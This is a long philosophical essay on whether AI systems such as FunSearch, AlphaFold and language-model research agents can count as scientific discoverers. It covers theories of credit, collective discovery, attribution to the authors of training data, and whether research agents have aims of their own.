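Duede and Friedman propose that a discoverer is whoever or whatever reveals or closes a gap in knowledge. A discoverer can reveal a gap by uncovering something that existing theory and expectations cannot accommodate, as Bell Burnell did. The finders of *Tiktaalik* instead closed a gap, by supplying the knowledge or method that a known, well-defined problem was missing. People usually do these things through competence and self-awareness, and Duede and Friedman think that cognitivists have mistaken these usual means for the achievement.

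This gap-spanning view gives the right answer about the thumped recorder. The farmers are a harder case. Duede and Friedman say that the farmers exposed an artefact by accident, that this is not success at revealing a gap, and that the archaeologists revealed the gap later. But the digging uncovered something that nobody's account of the period could accommodate, so if success depends only on the result, the farmers succeeded.

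If success has to come from something the finder is good at, the farmers no longer count as discoverers, but the definition again requires some competence. Bell Burnell was looking for quasars, so trying to find the thing can't be what separates her from the farmers. Duede and Friedman stress her response to the irregularity. Their view therefore seems to require at least a dependable ability to respond to the right features, but not that the finder can explain them or reflect on that ability. A machine could respond dependably in this way. The two sides then disagree about how much competence a discoverer needs, which is a narrower dispute than the one they describe.

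### FunSearch and the bin-packing rule

The main example of a machine closing a gap is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues applied it to several problems, including online bin packing, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (2023). In online bin packing, items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and each has to go into a bin before the next arrives. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Nobody knows the sizes of later items, so people rely on rules of thumb. First-fit uses the first bin with enough room. Best-fit uses the bin with the least room that will still take the item.

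FunSearch looks for better rules by repeating a cycle of proposal, scoring and revision:

1. People write a program that packs test items and counts the bins. They leave one part open to change, the function that scores each bin for the next item, and they start it off as best-fit.
2. FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function from a database, favouring high scorers, and puts them in a prompt with the better one second.
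3. A language model called Codey, which Google trained on computer code, writes the next version.
4. The test program runs the new version. FunSearch discards it if it fails or packs a bin beyond its capacity, and otherwise stores it with its score.
5. The cycle repeats, with around a million samples from the model in all. FunSearch keeps several populations of programs apart, and every four hours it wipes out the worse half and restarts them from the best programs in the others, so that the search does not get stuck on one idea.

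Best-fit can leave gaps too small for any later item. Suppose bins hold 150 units, items range from 20 to 100, and an item of size 40 arrives. If the open bins have gaps of 41 and 60, best-fit puts the item in the gap of 41. This wastes only one unit, and the best FunSearch rule for these items does the same. If the gaps are 50 and 65, best-fit uses the gap of 50 and wastes 10 units. The FunSearch rule uses the gap of 65, which leaves 25 units for a later item of 20 to 25. In general, the FunSearch rule uses a gap if the fit is tight, and otherwise leaves enough space for another item.

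The gains grow with the number of items, as there are more chances for something to come along and fill the space. Romera-Paredes and colleagues measured how many bins each rule used beyond a theoretical minimum:

| Test items | Best-fit | FunSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark, smallest set | 5.81% | 5.30% |
| Standard benchmark, largest set | 4.94% | 2.47% |
| Weibull distribution, 5,000 items | 3.98% | 0.68% |
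| Weibull distribution, 100,000 items | 3.79% | 0.03% |

(A Weibull distribution is a family of curves that describes item sizes in many real scheduling problems. FunSearch produced a separate rule for it.)

Duede and Friedman say that the system discovered the rule, although it had no general mathematical competence and no awareness of its own abilities. They object that, on the cognitivist view, it would be as if the rule had simply appeared. They are not quite consistent about the discoverer, crediting first the whole system and later the language model. The whole system is the better candidate. Romera-Paredes and colleagues believe that the model used little information about the problem, and describe it as a source of varied programs with "occasionally interesting ideas". Much of the remaining work was scoring and selecting those programs.

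A more serious difficulty is that there may have been no gap to close. Duede and Friedman say that mathematicians knew better rules must exist. But Herrmann and Pallez (2025), in *An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem*, found no earlier work on bin packing with these distributions of sizes, and think the most likely reason is that nobody considered the question important. Their own rule has two adjustable thresholds, one for a tight fit and one for a useful space, which they could tune on a laptop in a few minutes. On items sized 20 to 100, it uses 0.71 per cent fewer bins on average than FunSearch's rule. This counts against Duede and Friedman's claim that people could not have found such rules alone, though Herrmann and Pallez admit that knowing something could beat best-fit may have helped them.

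Herrmann and Pallez also doubt that anyone learned much from the rules. The rule for the Weibull items fits in a few lines of code, but they had to run experiments to find out how it behaves, as if they could not see the code. A threshold of about 20 describes much of its behaviour but appears nowhere in the code. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim and colleagues (2025) found through benchmarks that rules of this type generalise poorly to other mixes of sizes. Herrmann and Pallez think an interesting idea should give some insight into why a method works, and they hold a mathematical discovery to a higher standard. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) proposes a similar test for machine understanding: a new concept that makes people say "I get it now" and lets them build on it.

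These requirements apply more to the result than to the finder. The discovery of pulsars meets them because astronomers soon understood what Bell Burnell had found, but the Weibull rule meets them poorly, if at all.

Duede and Friedman would have done better to choose FunSearch's result on cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, on a grid with three positions in each dimension, in which no three points lie in a line. The mathematician Terence Tao called the question of how large these sets can be "perhaps my favourite open question", so there was certainly a gap here. In four of 140 attempts, FunSearch found a set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. On a related problem, it raised the lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with the number of dimensions from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

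That was a new result about a well-known problem, and the system reached it before anyone understood the program behind it. Romera-Paredes and colleagues then read the program and noticed that it treated the coordinates symmetrically. They told FunSearch to look only for symmetrical solutions, and the limit rose to 2.2202. A search can therefore find something new without understanding, as Duede and Friedman say, but about four-fifths of the total improvement came after people had understood something about the first result.

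### An imagined AlphaFold

Duede and Friedman also imagine a future version of AlphaFold that predicts the shapes of three proteins beyond the reach of current human methods. A fully automated process then builds a cure for hair loss around one of them, P2. Nobody knows the principles by which these proteins fold. They argue that it would be very odd to say that scientists can now use the structure of P2 but that it remains undiscovered. It also doesn't matter that AlphaFold only made a prediction, since François Englert and Peter Higgs received the 2013 Nobel Prize in Physics for the "theoretical discovery" of a mechanism that experiments confirmed much later.

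All this makes it plausible that there was a discovery, but doesn't establish who made it. The phrase they find natural, "the discovery of P2", doesn't specify a discoverer. A cognitivist can therefore use it while crediting the engineers who built AlphaFold, and someone who thinks that groups make discoveries can use it while crediting the people and the program together.

### Calculators, PCR and long searches

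If a discoverer needs no understanding, it is hard to see why a calculator is not one, or PCR, the polymerase chain reaction that laboratories use to copy DNA. Duede and Friedman exclude calculators and PCR because both only speed up the search for solutions "that we in principle can already secure". FunSearch and the future AlphaFold, by contrast, worked out how to close a gap.

If "in principle" allows unlimited time, people could list every possible set of points in the eight-dimensional cap set problem. The search is finite, though Romera-Paredes and colleagues put its size at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰, a number with more than 760 digits. People could also run FunSearch by hand, much as Herbert Simon's family ran Logic Theorist from index cards. This reading therefore excludes FunSearch along with the calculator.

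If the test is instead what people can do in practice, FunSearch still counts as a discoverer, but so do much older kinds of program. The lower bound of 2.2180 that FunSearch beat came from work with SAT solvers, which search for values that make a large logical formula true and need no language model or training. If FunSearch discovered the construction behind 2.2184, it is hard to say why a SAT solver did not discover the one behind 2.2180.

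A better criterion might be whether people knew beforehand that the procedure would produce a result. Someone who multiplies two numbers on a calculator knows that they will get an answer. Nobody knew that FunSearch would find 512 points, and 136 attempts failed to. But the user of a SAT solver often cannot tell whether it will finish in a reasonable time either, so this criterion would also count some long conventional searches as discovery. Duede and Friedman could accept that. Machine discovery would then be decades old, and language models would only have made it more common.

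### Whether the models of 2026 meet the conditions

Codey, the model in FunSearch, wrote short functions and did not have to explain them. The models of 2026 can explain why a result matters, relate it to earlier work and look for mistakes in it. They have also proved long-standing mathematical conjectures. They appear to satisfy both parts of the competence principle in at least some fields.

The worry about hidden reasons remains, but it matters less in some fields than in others. Every step of a proof is open to inspection, so it makes little difference whether the model arrived at it by some other route. A persuasive explanation of a hypothesis about the liver is weaker evidence, because the model may be better at explaining than at being right. The obvious remedy is a track record of beating chance on many different problems, which one confirmed hypothesis cannot supply. It would count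 even if nobody could follow what happens inside the model. (People are often in the same position: Duede and Friedman remark that scientists are notorious for not knowing how they reached their discoveries.)

The requirement for general knowledge of a field is no longer much of an obstacle. Duede and Friedman answer Halina partly by calling AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, a general system. This is a poor answer, because Halina had already explained that engineers can retrain the same algorithm for chess or the Japanese game shogi, but what it learns in one game does not carry over to another. Language models are a better answer, since one trained model can work on proteins, proofs and computer code. Whether they have imagination in Stuart's sense is harder to say. A model will readily list things a person might mean by "I'm fine", but Stuart thinks nobody understands imagination well enough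 to say which machines could have it.

Sceptics have most to say about meta-reflection. According to *Bridging the Gap* (2025), AI systems do not recognise when they need more information and cannot tell which fields they are competent in. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) objects that generative systems have no internal mechanism for verifying claims or maintaining beliefs, so they substitute fluent answers for evaluation.

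This claim is too sweeping for research agents, which search the literature, run code and submit proofs to a checker. The word "internal" is defensible, since people wrote FunSearch's scoring program and gave Co-Scientist an agent to criticize ideas. But Bell Burnell's group also relied on outside checks. Two colleagues observed the pulses with a different telescope and receiver, which ruled out a fault in hers, and nobody thinks less of the discovery because of that.

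The principle requires the finder to know when to distrust itself, which can at least be measured. Researchers can ask a model to attach a probability to each of its claims. If it gives 90 per cent to each of 200 claims, about 180 should turn out to be true, and if only 120 do, the model has a poor sense of its own reliability. Good results on settled questions might not carry over to open ones, where there are no known answers to check against, though human experts have the same problem. A cognitivist might reply that no such score amounts to real insight, because insight has to be conscious. The dispute would then be about machine consciousness, which a model's scientific success could not settle. Bergamaschi Ganapini writes that AI does not "yet" possess the required abilities, so her view allows that a machine could make discoveries once it has them.

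### The right to present a finding

Duede and Friedman often heard from scientists and theorists of science that even a system with all of these abilities would have an odd position in science. They state this objection as the *Standing Principle*: a finding is someone's discovery only if that person or group has the appropriate standing to present it to the relevant scientific community. Standing might come from being a trusted inquirer, from giving and asking for reasons with others, or from institutional credentials. If the principle is right, the researchers behind FunSearch, not FunSearch itself, discovered the bin-packing rule.

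Duede and Friedman first suggest that the principle may be false. Ignaz Semmelweis found in the nineteenth century that hand-washing reduced deadly fevers in maternity wards. Other doctors rejected the finding and ostracised him, and he died in an asylum. Someone with even less standing could easily have made a discovery that was rejected in the same way.

Bell Burnell describes the case of Charles Schisler, a US Air Force technician who used the radars at a missile-warning station in Alaska in 1967 and 1968 to find fourteen radio sources, ten or eleven of which were pulsars. His superiors did not see the significance, and he could not publish. Bell Burnell classes this as a near miss. She also says that a "good address" helped her own group, because journals are more likely to publish an outrageous claim quickly when it comes from a reputable laboratory. Standing clearly affects whether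 other scientists hear of a finding. It is less clear that it affects who found it, since publishing Schisler's results would not have changed what he had noticed in Alaska.

Duede and Friedman are mostly conciliatory, though. They grant that existing AI systems will usually lack standing, if standing matters, but they regard this as a historical accident and ask what principled reason there could be to keep denying standing to systems that make essential contributions.

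Duede and Friedman think that the abilities cognitivists care about are useful even though discovery doesn't require them. Finders who have to explain why a result matters do the first round of sorting themselves, before other people spend time and money on it, and their explanation helps show where further effort should go. Duede and Friedman say that a science that relies on machines will need other institutions to do these jobs. Until those institutions exist, scientists have a good reason to give less attention to a system that produces thousands of results, unless it can identify which ones are worth pursuing.

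Duede and Friedman still deny that AI systems should count as scientists or win Nobel Prizes. They say that crediting a system with a discovery does not give it the role of a scientist. But this is in tension with their claim that scientists who make discoveries deserve credit and praise because they have dealt successfully with a gap. By that standard, FunSearch deserves some praise too. Duede and Friedman therefore need another reason to deny prizes to AI systems, presumably one to do with a scientist's place in the community.

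Bell Burnell gave a reason of that sort for her own exclusion from the 1974 Nobel Prize in Physics, which Hewish shared for the discovery of pulsars. She argued that a supervisor bears the final responsibility if a project fails and so should benefit if it succeeds. She also argued that giving Nobel Prizes to research students would demean the prizes except in very exceptional cases, and that hers was not one. She was not modest about the discovery itself, and told the University of Cambridge that she was proud the prize had gone to "my stars".

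## The case that groups discover and a model can be a member

The 1968 paper that announced the first pulsar had five authors, yet people usually argue about whether Bell Burnell or Hewish discovered it. In *Decentring the discoverer*, Clark and Khosrowi (2022) argue that it is a mistake to look for a single discoverer. They argue that groups make discoveries, that the members of a group earn different shares of the credit, and that a program can be a member.

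They call the view they oppose *agent-centred*. On this view, the discoverer is one scientist or a small team who did all the work, or at least the important part, and succeeded because of particular abilities, such as insight or skill in interpretation. Everyone else is part of the background. The cognitivist view, which requires competence, is of this kind.

### Three ways to place AlphaFold

Clark and Khosrowi apply the agent-centred view to AlphaFold, which had predicted nearly a million protein structures when they wrote. If those predictions are discoveries, the discoverer could be AlphaFold, the people who built and used it, or both.

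AlphaFold fits the description badly. It did not choose its problem, and people put a great deal of engineering, supervision, and trial and error into making it work. It also lacks the abilities that agent-centred accounts ask for. AlphaFold does not know that protein structures help chemists to design drugs, so it cannot suggest a follow-up question or recognise the limits of a result. (Language models can now do some of this, so this part of the argument has aged.)

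The usual alternative is that scientists made the discoveries and AlphaFold was their tool. An essay from the American Academy of Arts & Sciences credits Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind with solving a fifty-year-old problem. Clark and Khosrowi argue that agent-centred accounts offer no good way to tell a discoverer from a tool. If discoverers are the people who interpret the results and see why they matter, then at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, the few lead researchers who draw the results together would be discoverers, and everyone who produced those results would be a tool.

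Clark and Khosrowi imagine a research assistant called Eric, who knows nothing about biochemistry. Following written instructions, Eric calculates the distances between pairs of amino acids and the angles of their chemical bonds, works out the shape of a protein, and gives it to the lead researcher, who judges whether it matters. He has done this for so long that the rest of the team could not come close to his speed and accuracy. It seems wrong to call Eric a key discoverer, because other people devised the procedure and interpreted the results. But he does work out structures that nobody knew, so he may still be discovering something. Clark and Khosrowi think we should treat Eric and AlphaFold alike, and that both belong somewhere between a tool and a full discoverer, a category the agent-centred view lacks.

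The comparison is a little unfair to AlphaFold. Eric follows rules that other people wrote, as Herbert Simon's family did with their index cards, whereas nobody wrote the rules that take AlphaFold from a sequence of amino acids to a shape. But Eric can notice that an instruction makes no sense and ask about it.

The remaining option is that AlphaFold and the scientists are all discoverers. Some agent-centred accounts allow for groups, and Stuart, in *Pragmatic Understanding and AI*, now accepts that teams that may include AI can understand things. Clark and Khosrowi object that AlphaFold would still lack the required abilities, that the account gives no reason to include AlphaFold but exclude the computers it runs on, and that all the discoverers would have equal standing. A defender could answer much of this by no longer requiring every discoverer to have the same abilities and by letting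 some count as discoverers more than others. The result would be very close to Clark and Khosrowi's own view.

### Fleming and penicillin

Clark and Khosrowi argue that even Alexander Fleming, who looks like the ideal single discoverer, fits the agent-centred picture poorly. In 1928 Fleming noticed that bacteria had failed to grow around a mould on one of his plates. The physiologist John Scott Burdon-Sanderson had seen the same thing near a *Penicillium* mould almost sixty years earlier, and by one count at least seven scientists had noticed the effect before Fleming.

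Fleming also did not turn the observation into a medicine. He could not purify the unstable substance, and nobody made progress in isolating it for a decade, according to *The Discovery of Penicillin*. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took up the work at Oxford, where their colleague Norman Heatley found a way to purify penicillin in bulk. A US government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, helped develop the drug. Fleming, Florey and Chain, but not Heatley, shared the 1945 Nobel Prize "for the discovery of penicillin and its curative effect in various infectious diseases", as quoted in *The Silent Pandemic*.

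Following the philosopher Samantha Copeland, Clark and Khosrowi suggest that the discovery was "in the air" and that someone else would have made it without Fleming. The history of the plate itself complicates this. Blake, in *The Penicillin Myth*, describes experiments by the bacteriologist Ronald Hare, who had worked in Fleming's department. Penicillin kills only growing bacteria, so a mould that lands on a plate of mature colonies has no visible effect. Hare could reproduce Fleming's plate if he added the mould and the bacteria together and kept the plate below 20 °C for four or five days. Weather records show a cool spell of about that kind while Fleming was away. If Hare is right, the accident was extraordinarily rare. (Other historians doubt that the famous plate was the starting point at all, since Fleming's first notebook entry on penicillin dates from two months after he supposedly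 found it.)

A rare accident can still lead to a finding that other people reach by another route, so Hare's theory doesn't refute the claim that Fleming was replaceable. But Clark and Khosrowi probably underrate him, because a count of people who had seen the effect before him leaves out what he did after seeing it. Hare recalled that he and his colleagues only glanced at the plate and forgot it, whereas Fleming investigated the mould, named its active substance, published his results and sent samples to anyone who asked.

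### Six features of a contribution

On Clark and Khosrowi's alternative, the *collective-centred view*, the discoverer is in the first instance a group of people and things. One member may have done nearly everything, but often no member did, and then only the group as a whole made the discovery. Each member's share of the credit depends on six features of what it contributed. Clark and Khosrowi apply them to AlphaFold's part in finding protein structures:

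| Feature | What it measures | Rating of AlphaFold |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How much difference the contribution made to the discovery | High: many structures would have come much later without it |
| Redundancy | How easily someone or something else could have done the same | Low, which strengthens its claim: it is specialised, and few institutions could afford to train it |
| Time and effort | How much work went into the contribution | High: it is far faster than a person but uses a great deal of computing |
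| Directness | Whether the work was aimed at this discovery or at research in general | High: predicting how a protein folds is a large part of finding its structure |
| Originality | Whether the contribution brought a new idea, method or interpretation | Plausibly high: it makes connections that people had not made |
| Leadership and independence | Whether the contributor set goals, chose methods or worked without detailed instructions | Low: it chose neither the questions nor the methods |

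All six come in degrees, and none is necessary or sufficient. A graduate student who spends 100 hours pipetting has some claim to the discovery, even if any other student could have done it. A mechanic who maintains the cooling system of CERN's particle accelerator may be very hard to replace, but the cooling serves every experiment, so the mechanic has a weaker claim to any one discovery than an engineer who designed a detector for it. Clark and Khosrowi conclude that AlphaFold is a strong candidate for membership, and even suggest that it may deserve more credit for protein structures than Fleming does for penicillin.

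The rating for originality depends on a distinction between two algorithms. People wrote the *learning algorithm*, the procedure by which AlphaFold adjusts itself to known structures, but not the *learned algorithm*, the method of getting from sequence to shape that training produced. One objection is that the people who built and trained the system still deserve the credit for both. Clark and Khosrowi answer that parents and teachers make our achievements possible without being entitled to all the credit for them. This is a fair reply to the argument that whoever enables a result deserves all the credit for it, but it doesn't show that AlphaFold is enough like a pupil to deserve any.

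The rating for time and effort is harder to defend. A student who pipettes for 100 hours gives up that time, and it seems fair to recognise that, but a computer gives up nothing. If effort earns credit because the contributor gives something up, AlphaFold should score close to zero, and the credit for its computing should go to whoever paid for it.

The same people and the same program can also deserve very different shares of the credit depending on whether the discovery is a method or one of its results. Hassabis and Jumper contributed directly to the discovery of a reliable method for predicting protein structures, but they did not work on most of the individual proteins whose shapes AlphaFold predicted, so their contribution to those structures was indirect.

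AlphaFold's low rating for leadership may not carry over to newer systems. Khosrowi (2026), in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, points out that AlphaFold worked toward a goal that people had set, whereas developers now build systems to suggest what scientists should work on. One of these, SciMuse, uses a language model to propose research ideas. When 110 leaders of research groups rated 4,400 of its proposals for interest, they gave nearly a quarter a 4 or 5 out of 5. Khosrowi warns that systems that predict research trends can also steer them, because scientists may take up a topic after a system has forecast that it will matter. A system could therefore have a large influence on a field's direction without intending to.

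### An illustration with numbers

Suppose a language model proposes a new drug target, the head of a laboratory runs the project that confirms it, and someone scores both from 0 to 3 on each of the six features. The scores below are illustrative and do not come from Clark and Khosrowi. The redundancy score measures how hard the contributor is to replace, so that a higher number always means a stronger claim.

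| Feature | Model | Laboratory head |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3 | 3 |
| Hard to replace | 1 | 2 |
| Time and effort | 0 | 3 |
| Directness | 3 | 2 |
| Originality | 3 | 1 |
| Leadership and independence | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **10** | **14** |

The model named the target, which nobody had suggested before, though other models might have named it too. The model was answering someone else's question and gave up nothing to do so. The head chose the question and spent years on the project, using mostly standard methods. If all six features count equally, the head scores 14 and the model 10. Without effort and leadership, the model scores 10 and the head 8.

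If effort and leadership each count *w* times as much as each of the other features, the head scores 8 + 6*w* and the model still scores 10, so the head leads whenever *w* is greater than one third. Clark and Khosrowi name the features that matter but don't give them weights, so their account doesn't settle whether *w* should be greater than one third.

Clark and Khosrowi would probably not be troubled by this, since they deny that the features are meant to produce a score and expect reasonable people to go on disagreeing about particular cases. But it limits how much their view can settle. Someone who considers the model an instrument can give most of the weight to leadership, someone who thinks the model made the discovery can give most of it to originality, and both can accept everything in their account. The two will at least know what they disagree about, whereas people who argue over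 the word "tool" often don't know what they disagree about.

The scores are also open to abuse. Clark and Khosrowi acknowledge that powerful people may exaggerate their contributions and that nobody may dare to contradict them. Power can raise a score even when nobody exaggerates. The head of a laboratory is highly relevant to every discovery made there simply because they could have cancelled the project, which hardly deserves credit. Clark and Khosrowi say their view needs safeguards against this, but they leave others to design them.

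### How far the group extends

If a program can belong to the group that makes a discovery, it is hard to say what should be excluded. AlphaFold depended on money, electricity and computers, as well as decades of earlier mathematics and code that other people had written.

Clark and Khosrowi answer that the six features exclude most of these. A funder makes a great difference to a project, but another funder could often have paid for it, and paying for research is not a direct contribution to a particular finding. A desktop computer is easy to replace. They advise comparing what happened only with realistic alternatives, so that nobody can dismiss a rare skill by imagining a world in which everyone has it. Borderline cases will remain, which Clark and Khosrowi regard as a strength of the view because people do disagree about such cases.

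Large instruments are harder to exclude from the group. Clark and Khosrowi allow that a supercomputer has a better claim to membership than a desktop computer because it is harder to replace. Bell Burnell's radio telescope was relevant to the discovery of pulsars, directly involved in it, and hard to replace, since it had taken two years to build. Yet few people would call it a co-discoverer. It stays out of the group only because it contributed no original idea and had no independence. Originality and independence are therefore the main features that separate members from equipment, and they are also the ones that people dispute for language models.

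One can also doubt whether a group, rather than its members, can discover anything. *Do Scientific Communities Understand?* argues that the case for treating scientific communities as real subjects of knowledge is "underwhelming", and that talk of what a community understands is better treated as a useful fiction. Clark and Khosrowi could accept this in most cases with little difficulty, since their six features apply to individual contributions. It would be a problem in the cases they care about most, where no single member did enough to be the discoverer. If the group is a fiction in those cases, there seems to be no discoverer at all, even though a discovery was made.

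Sprevak (2022), in *Commentary on ‘Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge’*, discusses the philosopher K. Brad Wray's objection that when a research team commits misconduct, the blame usually lands on one person, which suggests that credit belongs to individuals as well. But a result may need ten people to do their parts properly, while one person who invents data can ruin it. The group can therefore deserve the credit for a success even if a single member deserves the blame for a failure. Pritchard, in *Pritchard’s reply to commentaries on ‘Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge’*, adds that some of the blame for an assistant's false results may well belong to the head of the laboratory.

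### The people who wrote the training text

Language models raise the problem of the group's size in a way AlphaFold did not, because they learn from the writing of millions of people. Khosrowi, Clark and the historian Finola Finn took up this problem in *Diffusing the Creator*, which applies the collective-centred idea to images made with generative AI. They later extended it to text and computer code.

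The extended framework adds a feature called *control*, which is how precisely and reliably a contributor can steer the result. Unlike leadership, control does not require intentions. The framework also gives less weight to a contribution's other features when the contribution is less direct. One simple way to apply this to the drug target is to multiply each contributor's other points by their directness score divided by three. The model then has 7 points and the laboratory head has 12 × ⅔ = 8, so the head's lead shrinks from four points to one.

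Khosrowi and colleagues compare two imaginary users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, who differ in how much they control the result. Jake types "cat on a mat" and is happy with whatever comes out. Jill, an experienced artist, starts from her own sketch and corrects the program through many versions until it produces the picture she had in mind. Khosrowi and colleagues think Stable Diffusion has a stronger claim to Jake's picture than Jake does, but is closer to a tool when Jill uses it. If they are right, whether a program is a tool depends on how it is used rather than on what kind of program it is. A scientist who asks a language model for any promising drug target and tests the first one it suggests is like Jake. A scientist who already suspects a particular pathway and uses the model to work out the details is like Jill.

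As a group, the people who made the training material have little claim to be co-creators of a picture the program produces. Their work matters greatly to what the program can do, but they did not direct it towards any particular picture. An individual can have a better claim. Khosrowi and colleagues imagine Jamal, an artist who spent years developing a distinctive style that a program can now imitate. If engineers removed his pictures and retrained the program, it would lose that ability, so he may be a distant co-creator of the imitations. Removing the 27 snapshots that another contributor, Jimmy, took of his cat would make no noticeable difference.

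The same test applies to scientific papers, but it gives a strange result when two papers report the same finding. Suppose a model needs to have read at least one of papers A and B to propose a hypothesis. Removing either paper changes nothing because the other is still there, so the test gives neither paper's authors any credit, although removing both would make the hypothesis impossible. The Shapley value, a standard method from economics, avoids this by adding the contributors in every possible order and averaging the difference each one makes. Whichever paper is added first makes all the difference, so each gets half the credit. This is fairer, but engineers would have to retrain the model on an enormous number of combinations of papers. Without some such correction, researchers whose findings are well replicated would get the least credit, which is the opposite of what science needs.

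The scale of the training data makes it nearly impossible to trace whose work is in a given output, according to *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026). *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work* (2025) notes that training one model on another's text complicates this further. It also finds that some creative workers do not want credit for having trained a model. The public may be more willing to credit them. In the survey reported in *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), participants thought that both the user and the people whose works trained the model should be credited as authors when an AI generates an image.

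Scientists have an easier remedy than artists do, because they already cite work they build on without treating its authors as co-discoverers. Nobody credits the people who measured fish oil's effect on blood with discovering Don Swanson's treatment for Raynaud's syndrome. A research agent that searches the literature can cite the papers it retrieves, just as Swanson could, but it can't cite what the model absorbed during training and can no longer trace to a source. Creative Commons' *Attribution and AI Outputs* (2026) points out that a missing attribution also makes a claim harder to check, so the loss affects readers as well as the uncredited authors.

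### Credit that its owner cannot enjoy

Even if a model's contribution earns a share of the credit, it is unclear how the model would benefit. Credit rewards and encourages scientists and helps them get jobs and grants, but as far as anyone knows, none of these is of any use to AlphaFold.

Clark and Khosrowi reply with an example of two colleagues. Carol made the key contribution to a discovery but dislikes attention, while Jess contributed less and would love the recognition. It would be odd to give Jess more of the credit because she would enjoy it more. Clark and Khosrowi also mention posthumous credit, which the recipient can't enjoy. These examples show that credit should not depend on how much someone would appreciate it. But Carol has a career and a reputation, and so did the dead scientist, so the examples do not show that credit makes sense for something that never had any interests.

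Their other replies are better. Credit also records what someone has contributed, which helps others judge how far to rely on them, and a similar record would be useful for AI systems. If people get all the credit for work that a system partly did, they get too much, like an author who doesn't mention a ghostwriter. People can also overestimate their own part. Khosrowi and colleagues point out that Jake never sees what a slightly different prompt, or the same prompt on another day, would have produced, so he can easily believe he controlled the result.

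Clark and Khosrowi therefore suggest deciding separately who or what contributed to the knowledge and who should be rewarded for it. A program can count as a contributor, but there may be good reasons to reserve rewards for people. This answers the objection, but it also makes the claim that a model deserves credit more modest than it sounds, because the credit is only an accurate description of what the model did. A scientist who thinks models are only instruments could write the same description in a paper's methods section.

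## Whether research models have aims of their own

Suppose a scientist asks a language model which gene to test in a liver disease and gets one answer. A colleague gives the same question to a research agent, which spends three days reading papers, running code and sending instructions to a laboratory robot. Both systems might name the same gene. People who call models instruments would say that neither system was trying to find anything. Harari calls AI an agent, but his examples don't show that any system was trying to find something. Philosophers have several tests for whether a system has aims, and some give different results for the two systems.

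### Acting for a reason

The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that people act intentionally when a belief and a desire cause their action and give their reason for it. For example, a biochemist might add an inhibitor to a dish because she wants to block a protein and believes that the inhibitor blocks it. The belief and desire must cause her to add the inhibitor; it isn't enough that she has them.

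A model that answers a single prompt may well say that it chose a gene because the gene controls inflammation. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that reasons guide such an output and that the random draw that picks a model's words is a choice. In Keshet's view, any meaning in the words is derived rather than the model's own, and the model commits itself to nothing by producing them.

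Keshet is right that randomness doesn't amount to choice, but the rest of the argument is weaker. A complete description of the biochemist's neurons wouldn't mention beliefs either, yet she has them. So Keshet also needs the premise that thoughts have a kind of meaning that no learned procedure could produce. Keshet's question is also about moral responsibility, which requires more than acting for a reason. A three-year-old who fetches a stool to reach the biscuits acts for a reason, but few people would hold the child responsible.

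When a research agent writes a plan to a file and reads it back the next day, an investigator can alter the plan overnight and see whether the agent's work changes. If it does, the plan is one of the causes of that work. An explanation that a model adds after its answer cannot be tested this way, because it cannot have caused the answer.

It is harder to say whether the plan expresses a belief and a desire. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them. On this account, beliefs are states that carry information, can combine with different motives and change with new evidence. An agent that drops a hypothesis after a failed experiment and records why seems to meet some of these conditions. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that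 a model's words might refer to things in the world without the model intending anything by them, and finds no strong evidence that language models have the agency people attribute to them.

### Predicting a system by its goals

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett's test is easier to pass. On his view, a system has a goal if treating it as having that goal helps people predict or understand it better, and it needs no deeper mental state. Dung gives the example of a chess program, whose moves make more sense if one assumes that it is trying to capture the opponent's queen. A pocket calculator fails the test, because assuming that it wants to get its sums right doesn't make it any easier to predict.

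Dung thinks that accurate text prediction is the goal that best predicts a basic language model's behavior. Assuming that the model wants to cure liver disease adds little, since it would answer a question about cricket just as readily. The research agent, by contrast, will probably look for another database if its usual one goes down and try to repair its code if it crashes. An observer who knows only the assigned question could predict both responses.

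The agent therefore has the goal of answering the question, in Dennett's sense. But Dung counts even bacteria as having goals in this minimal sense, because they reliably avoid harmful substances.

### Learning what pays off later

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks instead at how a system came to behave as it does, and counts it as an agent if it has learned to produce outputs because of what they lead to. On this view, a program that learned to play Atari games from the score is an agent, because each move changes the next screen and the program learns to make moves that score nothing now but lead to points later. AlexNet, a program that labels photographs, is not an agent, because engineers trained it by giving it the right label for each picture, and its answer had no effect on which picture came next.

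The Atari program does this by a method called Q-learning. It keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent searches the literature before it runs an experiment. The search earns nothing, so R is 0, and the agent's current estimate for searching is also 0. But the search leads to a situation in which the best experiment has an estimated value of 10. With γ at 0.9, the correction is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so the estimate for searching goes up. After many rounds the agent searches first because searching has paid off.

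Butlin concludes that language models trained only to predict text are not agents, because during training their outputs never affect their later inputs. If engineers have also trained a model with rewards, whether it counts as an agent when giving a single answer depends on what one counts as an output. If the output is the whole answer, the training resembles playing a row of slot machines, which Butlin excludes because no choice changes the situation that follows. If each token is an output, every output changes the input for the next one, and the reward at the end can shape the first word. The ambiguity disappears for a research agent trained with rewards for completing long tasks with tools, because each search or experiment changes what it has to work with next.

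On Butlin's account, whether a system is an agent depends on its training as well as its behaviour. If two research systems behaved identically, but one was trained by reward and the other was trained to copy the first one's records, Butlin would call only the first an agent. On this view, watching a system work is not enough to settle the question, and laboratories do not always publish how they trained a model.

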